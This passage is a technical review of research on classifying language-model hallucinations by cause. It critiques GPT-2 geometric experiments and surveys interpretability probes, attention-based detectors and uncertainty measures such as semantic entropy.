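The paper's one printed example of misrouting doesn't show it, because the text stays on the right subject. GPT-2 continued the bank prompt with "deposits", which is the sensible reading, and then wrote about banks in London and Cairo. The grammar is poor and the facts may be invented.

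The printed weak-context sample doesn't fit either. GPT-2 continued "It is" with a remark about financial flows from Thai crocodile feed, which is not vague text but resembles the specific passages that Kwon and Zou got from larger models. These two samples show that a prompt's label doesn't reliably describe its output, though they can't show what happened in the other passages.

The definitions also overlap. According to the survey, center-drift happens when context is "weak or ambiguous", so the ambiguous prompts meant to provoke misrouting should cause center-drift instead. If both groups of prompts produce the same type of error, their failure to separate is expected, whatever the model's size.

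A better misrouting prompt would be one that GPT-2 answers wrongly even though it has answered a slightly different wording correctly, as in Simhi and colleagues' method. Finding enough of these prompts might be hard because GPT-2-small answers few factual questions reliably.

### Rare words and topics

The coverage-gap prompts contain unusual words, which could explain the entire static result. The survey found that rare words have longer embeddings in GPT-2. A prompt about xenoplasmic refractometry is likely to produce more technical vocabulary, and the printed continuation includes "primordial nucleic acids". Such words would raise the static norms even if GPT-2 knew the subject well. Korun lists word frequency as a possible confound but still reports as the headline result that coverage gaps are the most geometrically distinctive type.

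An experiment could separate the explanations by varying both word rarity and whether GPT-2 has learned the fact. Some prompts could use rare words to ask about facts it has learned, and others could use common words to ask about facts it hasn't, such as the opening date of a small museum. The second group should have unusual norms if norm tracks missing knowledge, while the first group should if norm tracks rarity.

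Topic may explain part of the max_sim result too. The whitened clusters come from 40 calibration passages on subjects such as politics, sport and economics. A sentence about a bank resembles those passages more than a sentence about invented geology does, so it should lie closer to some centroid even if neither contains an error.

Topic effects of this kind can be large. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B right and wrong answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events and word counts. One of their metrics, hidden score, measures how spread out a response's hidden states are. It detected the most badly wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92 in math, 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting. With the three subjects mixed together, the AUROC fell to 0.57, because the scores differed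 more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

Yeats and colleagues largely solved this problem by comparing each response with copies that differed only in the answer. For slightly wrong answers in the mixed set, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.96. Korun's experiments could use a similar control by comparing a prompt that names no museum with the same prompt plus a museum's name. Both prompts would then share a topic and most of their words.

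### Two meanings of *H*(*v*)

*H*(*v*) means different things in the two papers. In the survey, it is the average similarity to the five best-matching centroids. In the whitening paper, it is an entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread across all 40 centroids after a softmax converts their similarities to probabilities.

The two can point in opposite directions. This table compares two invented tokens:

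| Similarities to the 40 centroids | max_sim | *H*(*v*) in the survey | *H*(*v*) in the whitening paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to one, 0.1 to the rest | 0.9 | 0.26 | Just below the maximum |
| 0.3 to all of them | 0.3 | 0.30 | Maximum |

High entropy means that a token doesn't favor any cluster. The whitening paper still predicts high *H*(*v*) for misrouting and low *H*(*v*) for weak context, as the survey did. Under the new definition, a model that commits to one cluster should have low entropy, so the prediction is backwards. In the table, the survey's version also gives the committed token a slightly lower score than the uncommitted one, and only max_sim clearly measures commitment.

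The whitening paper's summary of the induction paper also doesn't match the posted version. The summary says that static embeddings don't encode the type of hallucination and that contextual norm separates coverage gaps robustly. The posted paper reports almost the reverse, with a robust static difference and a contextual one that usually isn't significant. The summary also cites results from a single run, so it probably describes an earlier version, from before Korun added the 20 repeats.

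### The capacity hypothesis

The whitening paper considers two explanations for why weak context and misrouting don't separate. One, which Korun calls the capacity hypothesis, is that GPT-2-small is too small to represent the difference. The other, spectral mixing, is that the difference exists in only some directions of the hidden states, and measures that combine all the directions obscure it.

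To test for spectral mixing, Korun divided the 768 principal components into six bands and repeated the analysis in each. No band separated weak context from misrouting in more than 15% of runs. Korun concludes that the spectral hypothesis is wrong and that the failure is a capacity limitation.

The evidence against spectral mixing is weaker than this suggests, because the band analysis used only 15 prompts per type. At that sample size, a real difference of *r* = 0.21 would be significant only about 17% of the time, which is close to what Korun observed. In the band with the least variance, the median *r* for max_sim was 0.23, and the direction was the same in 16 of 20 runs. Korun called nearly the same numbers an emerging signal when they came from the full whitened analysis.

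Misrouting and coverage gaps also differed strongly in that lowest band, and the differences survived correction in 16 of 20 runs. Korun calls them genuine because they appear at both token and prompt level. But the band analysis used the same small prompt set that produced the false entropy result. That result looked even stronger, surviving correction in all 20 runs in the highest band. Nobody has repeated the low-band result with more prompts.

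Even a firm rejection of spectral mixing wouldn't establish a capacity limit. The two groups of prompts may provoke the same kind of error or no consistent kind, for the reasons given above. Korun measured only the last layer, so the difference could also appear in earlier ones, or detecting it could require a different measure.

Korun predicts that the gap between weak context and misrouting will widen in larger models, and acknowledges that this is untested. The prediction is easy to check, since GPT-2 comes in larger sizes and the survey already used one of them. But a wider gap with the current prompts would be hard to interpret, because any competent language model should represent "It is" differently from a half-finished sentence about a bank, whether or not it then makes an error. The test would be evidence about hallucination only if someone had first checked that the outputs contained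 errors of the intended types.

### Larger models

No one seems to have published a replication of Korun's experiments on a larger model. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, calls Korun's scheme the closest to his own but measures whole sentences from outside the model. Studies that use probes on larger models rely on labeled errors and different methods.

Yeom and colleagues found that larger models gave more decisive wrong answers, which resembles the firmer commitment that Korun predicts. But they found this only in instruction-tuned models, so size alone may not be enough to produce it in a base model like GPT-2.

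The study most similar to Korun's is *Hallucination Basins* by Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), which tests models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They propose that hallucinated answers get pulled into a "basin", a region of hidden states where the input has little influence on the output. They define its center by averaging hidden states from nearly empty prompts such as "The" and "Hello", which is similar to Korun's weak-context condition. In their theory, though, this pull occurs on clear factual questions, while Korun expects drift toward the center when the prompt is weak.

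Cherukuri and Varshney didn't try to separate types of hallucination. They tested whether distance from a centroid distinguishes hallucinated answers from factual ones. These are the AUROCs on four benchmarks, each from the layer that worked best:

| Model | HaluEval questions | MuSiQue | HaluEval summaries | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
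| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.94 |

Cherukuri and Varshney conclude that the geometry depends on the task, with clear basins for short factual questions and overlapping ones for summaries and common misconceptions. The results for the smaller models fit this, but the results for the two largest are the reverse, with weak separation on HaluEval questions and strong separation on TruthfulQA's misconceptions. They write in the discussion that TruthfulQA scores are close to chance in all models, which contradicts their figures.

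The perfect scores are suspicious too. Llama 3.2 1B separates the MuSiQue answers completely after one layer, before it can have done much processing, so the two sets of answers probably differ in wording or format. HaluEval may have a similar problem because, as Marín notes, ChatGPT wrote its false answers on request.

Separation did not consistently improve with size among the largest models, which were tested on two benchmarks. Between the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, it rose from 0.77 to 0.94 on TruthfulQA but fell from 0.99 to 0.57 on HaluEval questions. The two models come from different releases, and the larger one was tested on only 1,000 examples per benchmark, so size may not be the reason for either change.

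## Telling the types apart from a model's internal activity

Several teams have looked inside models much larger than GPT-2-small for signs of what caused an error. An internal signal is good evidence of a cause only if it differs between causes, not just between right and wrong answers. Researchers must also label the errors without using that signal, or the result is circular. The evidence is stronger if the signal carries over to new datasets and if changing it changes the output. Simhi and colleagues labeled errors independently, through repeated questioning, but their probes had modest accuracy. None of the studies below meets all these conditions.

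### Gathering facts and selecting an answer

Each layer of a model has two main parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, using many separate units called heads. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position on its own. Earlier research on correct answers found that MLPs retrieve facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's name, and attention heads then select the fact that answers the question.

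Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* that either step can fail. If a model retrieves nothing useful about Tarnley, they would call the error an enrichment hallucination, which resembles a coverage gap. If it retrieves 1924 but outputs 1911, they would call the error an extraction hallucination, which resembles misrouting.

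The researchers tested three models on fill-in-the-blank facts such as "The capital city of France is". To classify the errors, they used the logit lens, which converts the internal numbers at any layer into scores for every token, as if that layer were the last. An error counts as an extraction error if the right answer ranks in the top 1% of the vocabulary (320 tokens for Llama-2) in at least one layer's MLP output for the subject.

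| Model | Correct answers (%) | Enrichment (% of errors) | Extraction (% of errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 50 | 22 | 78 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 25 | 30 | 70 |
| GPT-J 6B | 27 | 67 | 33 |

This rule makes it easy for an error to count as extraction. Ranking among the top 320 tokens is weak evidence that the model has the answer, and the rule uses the best rank from any layer. If the answer's rank were random and independent in each of GPT-J's 28 layers, it would reach the top 1% at least once about 25% of the time. The actual figure was 33%, so many of GPT-J's extraction errors could be due to chance. Llama-2's 78% is much harder to explain by chance.

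The team then looked for the parts of the network that caused each type of error. They added random noise to the subject's name, kept the noise that moved the model toward the right answer, and swapped individual internal outputs between the noisy and original runs. Lower-layer MLPs mattered most for enrichment errors, and upper-layer attention heads mattered most for extraction errors. This is decent evidence of two mechanisms, but the labels for the error types also came from MLP outputs, which makes the MLP finding less surprising. The cutoff for keeping noise was also loose, since it let the wrong answer remain up to 2.7 times as likely as the right one.

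Adding noise fixed extraction errors in 55% of attempts and enrichment errors in 14%, which fits the idea that misrouted answers are easier to recover. The paper reports slightly lower entropy for enrichment errors (4.54) than for extraction errors (4.76), which indicates that models were slightly more certain when making enrichment errors, but its text states the opposite.

Yu and colleagues also trained the models to promote the right answer in the MLPs and to favor it over the wrong one in the attention heads. Llama-2's accuracy on reworded versions of questions it had originally got wrong reached 48%, compared with 42% after ordinary fine-tuning. But they supplied the right answers during training and applied both repairs to every question, so the experiment doesn't test whether the two types need different repairs.

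### Features for familiar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for a signal that a model recognizes the subject of a question. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each *d<sub>j</sub>* is a fixed direction, *a<sub>j</sub>* is its strength in this hidden state (usually zero), and *b* is a constant. The directions, called features, often correspond to recognizable properties of the text.

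The team asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labeled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels came from the model's answers, independently of the features, but they could be wrong because a model can correctly guess some facts about an unfamiliar entity or fail to recall facts about a familiar one.

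Some features in the middle layers were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. The best features worked for all four kinds of entity. One unknown-entity feature was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and a nonexistent Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The unknown-entity features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

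The researchers then steered the model by adding a multiple of one feature's direction to the hidden state. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state, which is a large disturbance, but the researchers also tested random features at the same strength for comparison. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

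The unknown-entity feature also reduced how much later attention heads drew on the entity's name. Those heads normally extract facts about the entity, so the feature seems to interfere with the selection step that Yu and colleagues studied.

This is the best evidence so far of an internal signal related to coverage gaps, because the labels were independent and the signal both generalized and affected the output. But the signal concerns the subject, not the particular fact. A model may have stored a lot about the Tarnley Museum but not its opening date. If it recognizes the museum and gives the wrong date, the cause could still be either a coverage gap or misrouting.

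Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict a wrong answer before the model gives it. The best one in the chat version of the older Gemma 2B had an AUROC of 0.73. It was most active on text about undisclosed information, such as a news report of a fire whose cause was still under investigation. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports directions that separate upcoming correct answers from errors, even when the surrounding context changes. Neither signal distinguishes between causes of error. The 2025 paper calls the facts behind the errors "forgotten", but a wrong answer alone doesn't show that the model ever stored the fact.

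### When recognition suppresses a refusal

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers such questions. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default in chats, and features for familiar names and known answers suppress it. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, these features suppress the default and the model answers "Basketball". If the user asks about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the default stays active and the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, such as chess.

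This circuit can misfire. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It had also declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

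The circuit explains why Haiku answered at all, which is part of explaining how a coverage gap leads to a hallucination, but it doesn't explain why the answer was wrong. The error was misrouting if Haiku could name one of Karpathy's real papers when asked in another way, and a coverage gap if it had stored none of them. The researchers describe the answer as a plausible guess, but the internal evidence doesn't show which type of error it was.

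The evidence also comes from a handful of prompts, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Unexpectedly, activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### Errors that look like correct recall

If these signals mostly track familiarity, errors about familiar subjects should be hard to distinguish from correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using 12,293 factual prompts.

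They sorted each model's errors by how much the subject's name had influenced the output, which they measured by blocking attention from the name and calculating how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called an error an *associated hallucination* if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise. For example, "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" could be an associated error, because the model has a strong link between Obama and Chicago. If a model has stored nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston and gives Portland as her birthplace, the error is probably unassociated.

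The researchers then tested how well five signals separated each type of error from correct answers. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
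| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. The low scores for associated errors support this, but 0.69 is clearly better than guessing, so hidden states may still contain some information about correctness.

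The labels are partly circular. An error counts as unassociated because the subject's name had little influence on the output, so a probe that reads attention or the last hidden state may just be detecting the labeling rule. The researchers acknowledge this for attention and argue that their tests on other parts of the network are independent. Page views are a better check because they come from outside the model, and show nearly the same pattern. This makes the main finding more convincing but also suggests that much of what the probes detect is how famous the subject is.

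Associated errors could also mix misrouting with coverage gaps, because the researchers didn't check whether the model could give the right answer when asked differently. Suppose a model has learned a lot about Tarnley's town but never the museum's opening date, and it guesses the date from the town's history. Blocking the word "Tarnley" would change that guess a lot, so this coverage gap would count as an associated error. A cleaner experiment would label errors by repeated questioning, as Simhi and colleagues did, and match the subjects for popularity before training the probes.

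Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors. They were more common with popular subjects, where 14% of all answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. A detector that works only on unassociated errors would therefore catch many errors, but it would miss many of those on the topics people ask about most.

The researchers also trained LLaMA to decline to answer. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type but only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had originally answered correctly. Even after training on associated errors, it declined only 33% of questions of that type.

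### Attention and the source of the error

In their November 2025 attention study, Hajji and colleagues avoided circular labels by using the dataset to determine the type of error in advance. Extrinsic errors come from questions about Wikipedia pages and about things that don't exist. Intrinsic errors come from questions about passages that lack the answer, contradict common knowledge or contradict themselves. They tested error detectors on six open models.

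One of the detectors was semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of sampled answers. The others build on RAUQ, a method that combines attention with the model's probabilities. It updates a confidence score at each token:

$$c_t = \alpha p_t + (1-\alpha)\,a_t\,c_{t-1}$$

Here *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of the current token, *a<sub>t</sub>* is an attention weight, and α sets the balance between them. The original method uses attention to the previous token. Hajji and colleagues also tried the average attention to the whole prompt, reasoning that a model with low attention to a supplied passage is probably not using it.

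Semantic entropy did best on extrinsic errors, and attention to the prompt did best on intrinsic ones. The difference was especially clear when Qwen2.5 7B answered questions about self-contradictory passages: semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while the attention method had 0.72. This is probably because a model gives varied answers when it lacks the needed information, but repeats the same wrong answer when a passage misleads it.

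The new form of attention added little here, since the original RAUQ scored 0.71. The team also chose α to maximize AUROC on the same benchmarks as the main tests, so the attention scores are probably somewhat too high.

These tests don't separate the causes directly, because each one checks whether an answer is wrong within one group of datasets, not which group an error came from. An operator could try combining the two detectors, treating varied answers as a sign of an extrinsic error, but the study doesn't test that. The groups also don't match the three causes. A wrong answer about a Wikipedia page could come from misrouting or a coverage gap, and a clear question about a passage that omits the answer isn't weak context. The study also doesn't change the model's attention to see whether the answer changes.

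A detector may do well on the combined data partly by identifying which dataset a question came from. Mistral's uncertainty scores were highest for questions about nonexistent things, lower for questions that couldn't be answered from the passage, and lowest for questions that could. But Hajji and colleagues note that the signal was less distinct within the reading-comprehension dataset alone.

### Hidden-state drift in longer contexts

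Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, tracked how a model's internal activity changes as its context gets longer. They added text to questions from TruthfulQA over 15 rounds. In one version the added text was relevant and mostly accurate, with some subtle errors, and in the other it was irrelevant. They tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

The researchers measured changes in attention and drift, which they defined as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the current hidden state and the original one. They conclude that hallucination and drift grow together and level off after five to seven rounds. They also conclude that relevant text produces confident, self-consistent errors, while irrelevant text makes the model go off topic. They propose a "locking" threshold, beyond which errors resist correction, at a Jensen–Shannon divergence (one measure of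 attention change) of about 0.69.

The threshold is probably an artifact. To compare prompts of different lengths, the researchers padded the shorter attention pattern with near-zero values, so adding text pushes the divergence toward its maximum whether or not the model makes an error. That maximum is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, and every model was already above 0.67 after the first round. A second attention measure differed by no more than 0.0001 between the smaller and larger model in each family, in every round shown. Models in a family usually share a tokenizer, so this second measure seems to track prompt length.

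The hallucination rates have a similar problem. From the seventh round on, all six models had the same average similarity to the reference answers, 0.8228 with relevant text and 0.8119 with irrelevant text. Six different models are very unlikely to get the same averages, so the scoring program may have read the added text, which was the same for every model, instead of the answers.

The hidden-state results don't fit the paper's account either. With relevant text, drift in the smaller Qwen model fell from 0.155 to 0.115 between the first and last rounds. The larger Qwen model drifted more with irrelevant text than with relevant text, although the paper describes the opposite as the general pattern. Wei and colleagues say they have causal evidence that drift raises the risk of hallucination, but they changed only the text. To test the claim, they would have to change the drift while keeping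 the text the same.

### What geometric detectors respond to

Yeats and colleagues' experiment, which showed how topic can overwhelm a detector, also tested what else the detectors respond to. The researchers wrote the responses themselves, which gave them full control over the type of error. But because the model didn't produce the errors, none of them was caused by misrouting or a coverage gap.

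Besides hidden score, they tested matrix entropy, which also measures how spread out the hidden states are, and attention score, which measures how much tokens attend to themselves. The table gives the AUROCs for math, history and counting questions combined.

| Problem with the response | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
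| Hedging, such as "maybe" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Repeated, inconsistent answers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Response cut off early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The detectors were much better at identifying irrelevant or broken responses than wrong numbers. In math, hidden score detected added hedging (AUROC 0.99) even better than a badly wrong product. Detecting hedging is of little use for finding false answers, since a hedged answer may be correct.

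The paper describes hidden score and attention score as not responding to inconsistent answers, but an AUROC of 0.03 means a very strong response in the opposite direction. Reversing the score would make it 0.97. A combination of these measures could therefore probably tell some kinds of flawed text apart. But those kinds describe the form of the response, so a fluent sentence with the wrong museum date would look like a wrong number whether the cause was misrouting or a coverage gap.

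*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) measures how close a hidden state is to the boundary where the model would choose a different token. Wrong answers tended to be closer to that boundary than correct ones, which makes sense because many errors are narrow choices between candidates. Again, this separates right answers from wrong ones but not one type of hallucination from another, because a narrow choice could be between a stored answer and a competitor or between two guesses.

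### Detecting uncertainty without expressing it

In *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) argue more broadly that models reliably detect questions they can't answer, but that this information barely affects the output. They compared 500 factual questions that models usually answer correctly, hallucination-prone questions that models answer correctly 20% to 30% of the time, and 2,000 impossible questions. The impossible set includes underspecified questions, so this is one of the few studies of internal activity that cover something like weak context. But the set also includes questions with false premises, and the results don't separate the two.

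One of their measures is local dimensionality, which estimates how many independent directions nearby hidden states vary in:

| Model | Factual | Hallucination-prone | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.79 | 15.09 | 18.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.71 | 12.62 | 14.27 |
| Qwen3 32B | 10.41 | 14.70 | 16.76 |

The order is the same in all three models, which is encouraging for efforts to separate more than right and wrong. However, the paper describes uncertain questions as having two to three times the dimensionality of factual ones, but the ratios in this table are only 1.3 to 1.6. Differences in topic or wording could also explain part of the pattern, because Gemini and Claude generated the factual set, while the hallucination-prone set combines TruthfulQA with questions about obscure subjects.

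The most striking result comes from an intervention in two 3-billion-parameter models. Ruscio and Thompson trained a classifier to distinguish factual from uncertain questions by their hidden states *h*. They then used its output to raise the score of a token such as "unsure":

$$z' = z + \gamma\,P(\text{uncertain}\mid h)\,e_{\text{unsure}}$$

Here *z* is the list of logits, *e*<sub>unsure</sub> selects the chosen token, and γ sets the strength. The refusal rate on the hallucination-prone questions rose from 0% to 100% in Llama 3.2 3B and to 99.75% in Qwen2.5 3B.

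This shows that the hidden states contain enough information to tell the question sets apart, but not that the models detect their own errors. According to the paper, models answer 20% to 30% of these questions correctly, so refusing all of them also loses the correct answers. The classifier seems to have learned which set a question belongs to, and a large enough γ will then produce the chosen token every time. The paper doesn't report how often the same intervention makes the models refuse factual questions.

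A second intervention pushed the hidden states of factual questions toward those of uncertain ones. This changed the output in 99.75% of cases for Llama and 89% for Qwen, but a separate comparison with random directions makes these results less impressive. In the middle layers, a large push along the uncertainty direction changed Llama's top token 79% of the time, compared with 74% for a random direction. For Qwen, the figures were 27% and 26%. The gap was wider in Llama's late layers (66% against 43%) and Qwen's early ones (53% against 27%).

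Ruscio and Thompson blame pretraining for the gap between detection and output. For each training example, the loss pushes the predicted probabilities *p* toward a target *y* that gives probability 1 to the token that actually came next. The gradient with respect to the logits is *p* − *y*, which is zero only when the model also gives that token probability 1. They conclude that training always pushes models toward confident answers.

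That is true for a single example but not on average. Suppose otherwise identical passages continue with 1911 half the time and 1924 the other half. The two gradients cancel when the model gives each year a probability of 0.5, so the loss is lowest there. Kalai and colleagues rely on this same calibration. Pretraining can therefore teach a model to spread its probability over several dates, though it does much less to teach the model to write "I don't know".

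## Telling the types apart from answers alone

Most people who use a commercial model can't read its hidden states, but they can see the question, any documents they supplied and the answer, and they can ask again. Researchers have tried to diagnose errors from this material by measuring how much a model's answers to the same question vary, or how close an answer is to the question and the documents.

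### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question ten times at temperature 1. Another model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "1911" and "It opened in 1911" count as one meaning. The score is the entropy of the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

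In the simpler version of the method, *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of answers in group *c*. If six of ten answers date the Tarnley Museum to 1911 and four to 1924, the score is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. The score is 0 if all ten answers give 1911, and it reaches its maximum, 2.30, if all ten give different dates.

Semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of datasets and models, mostly from the Llama 2 generation. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, scored 0.69. Semantic entropy can still group answers incorrectly. When a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service sometimes as 1 October 1998 and sometimes just as 1998, the method counted that as disagreement.

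Farquhar's team designed the score to detect answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They attribute these errors to a lack of knowledge. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) argue instead that the models have the knowledge but retrieve it unreliably. They collected 150 answers to each of 200 factual questions from ten models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and found that the models often gave both right and wrong answers to the same question.

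As with Kim and colleagues' semantic illusions, an occasional right answer may just be a lucky guess. About 81% of the answers were wrong. One question was who won the men's singles at Wimbledon in 2022. A model could easily guess the answer, Novak Djokovic, because he had also won the year before.

Ricco and colleagues also turned each answer into a list of 384 numbers and looked for the direction that best separates right answers from wrong ones. After someone had labeled 30 to 50 answers, the method labeled the rest with 87% accuracy and an F1 of 91. This is only a modest improvement over calling every answer wrong, which would be about 81% accurate, with an F1 of about 89 if wrong answers are the class being scored. Labeling the first 30 answers to a question also requires already knowing the right one.

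### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy can't flag an error that a model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers have the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The definition nearly guarantees this result, because an error that never varies scores at least as low as any correct answer.

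In tests of Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, varying errors were much rarer in larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.

A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because models rarely share them. Of the questions to which Qwen2.5 14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B repeatedly gave that answer to only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues had a second model read the question and answer, and trained a probe on that model's hidden states. For science questions answered by Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on Llama 3.1 70B detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a probe on Qwen. An outsider could do this with any open model, given enough labeled examples.

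Either kind of error can have more than one cause. In each row below, a user asks the same question ten times, meaning Tarnley, which opened in 1924.

| Cause | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap, varying guesses | 1911 four times, 1908 three times, 1931 three times | 1.09 |
| Coverage gap, one favorite guess | 1911 ten times | 0 |
| Misrouting, close contest | 1911 six times, 1924 four times | 0.67 |
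| Misrouting, strong competitor | 1911 ten times | 0 |
| Weak context, model switches between museums | 1911 six times, 1924 four times | 0.67 |
| Weak context, model always assumes Fellgate | 1911 ten times | 0 |

The zero for a strong competitor is the case of confident errors despite knowledge. A misconception learned in training would also score 0.

### Ambiguity or ignorance?

Statisticians distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is inherent in the task, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing enough. For a language model, an ambiguous question creates aleatoric uncertainty and a missing fact creates epistemic uncertainty. A method that could measure the two separately should be able to tell weak context from a coverage gap. It would not identify misrouting as a separate type, because misrouting looks like epistemic uncertainty when the answers vary and like low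 uncertainty when they don't.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 uncertainty measures on 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer. Another, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War," has several right answers, any one of which is enough. The third has a vague phrase in place of a key detail, so the sensible reply is to ask for clarification.

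The scores below, averaged over five models, measure how much rejecting the most uncertain answers improves the remaining set. A score of 1 means the answers were rejected in a perfect order, and 0 means the order was no better than random.

| Measure | Single right answer | Several right answers | Single-answer and vague questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
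| Model's stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

All 16 measures got worse when a question had several right answers or was vague, but for opposite reasons. If *N* answers are equally good and a model spreads its probability evenly, each has a probability of 1/*N* and an uncertainty of log *N*, so the score rises although nothing is wrong. When a question was vague, the models usually picked one reading and answered confidently instead of asking, so the scores were lower than for ordinary wrong answers. An operator who treats high uncertainty as a sign of ambiguity would flag questions with several right answers and miss the vague ones.

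The average score for stated confidence combines very different results from different models. On questions with one right answer, stated confidence scored 0.86 for GPT-4.1 and about 0.43 for two smaller models. The study did not include reasoning models.

### What the answer distribution can't reveal

More samples won't solve this problem. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) compare a model's distribution over answers, *p*, with the true distribution, *p*\*:

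$$\underbrace{CE(p^*,p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{KL(p^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The total on the left is the cross-entropy. *H* is the entropy of the true distribution, and *KL* measures how far the model's distribution is from it.

Suppose a model answers 1924 half the time and 1911 half the time. If both dates are equally valid because the question could mean either museum, the epistemic term is 0. If only 1924 is valid, it is ln 2, or about 0.69. The distribution of the model's answers is the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only that distribution can distinguish the two cases. Tomov's team prove this for any distribution of answers.

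The usual measures work on trivia because each question has one right answer, which makes the aleatoric term zero. A model that spreads its probability widely can't be giving much to the right answer, so high entropy on these questions always means the model doesn't know the answer.

Their experiments fit the theory. They scored each measure by how often it correctly identified which of two questions had the higher true epistemic uncertainty for the model, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, but 0.52 to 0.59 on one set of questions with several valid answers and 0.57 to 0.67 on another.

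These questions are clear, so the experiment doesn't test weak context directly. The standard for ignorance is also debatable, because the researchers estimated the true distribution of answers from how often facts appear in Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", this method gives Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. A model that always answers Elsa is always right, but it would count as highly ignorant because it never names Anna.

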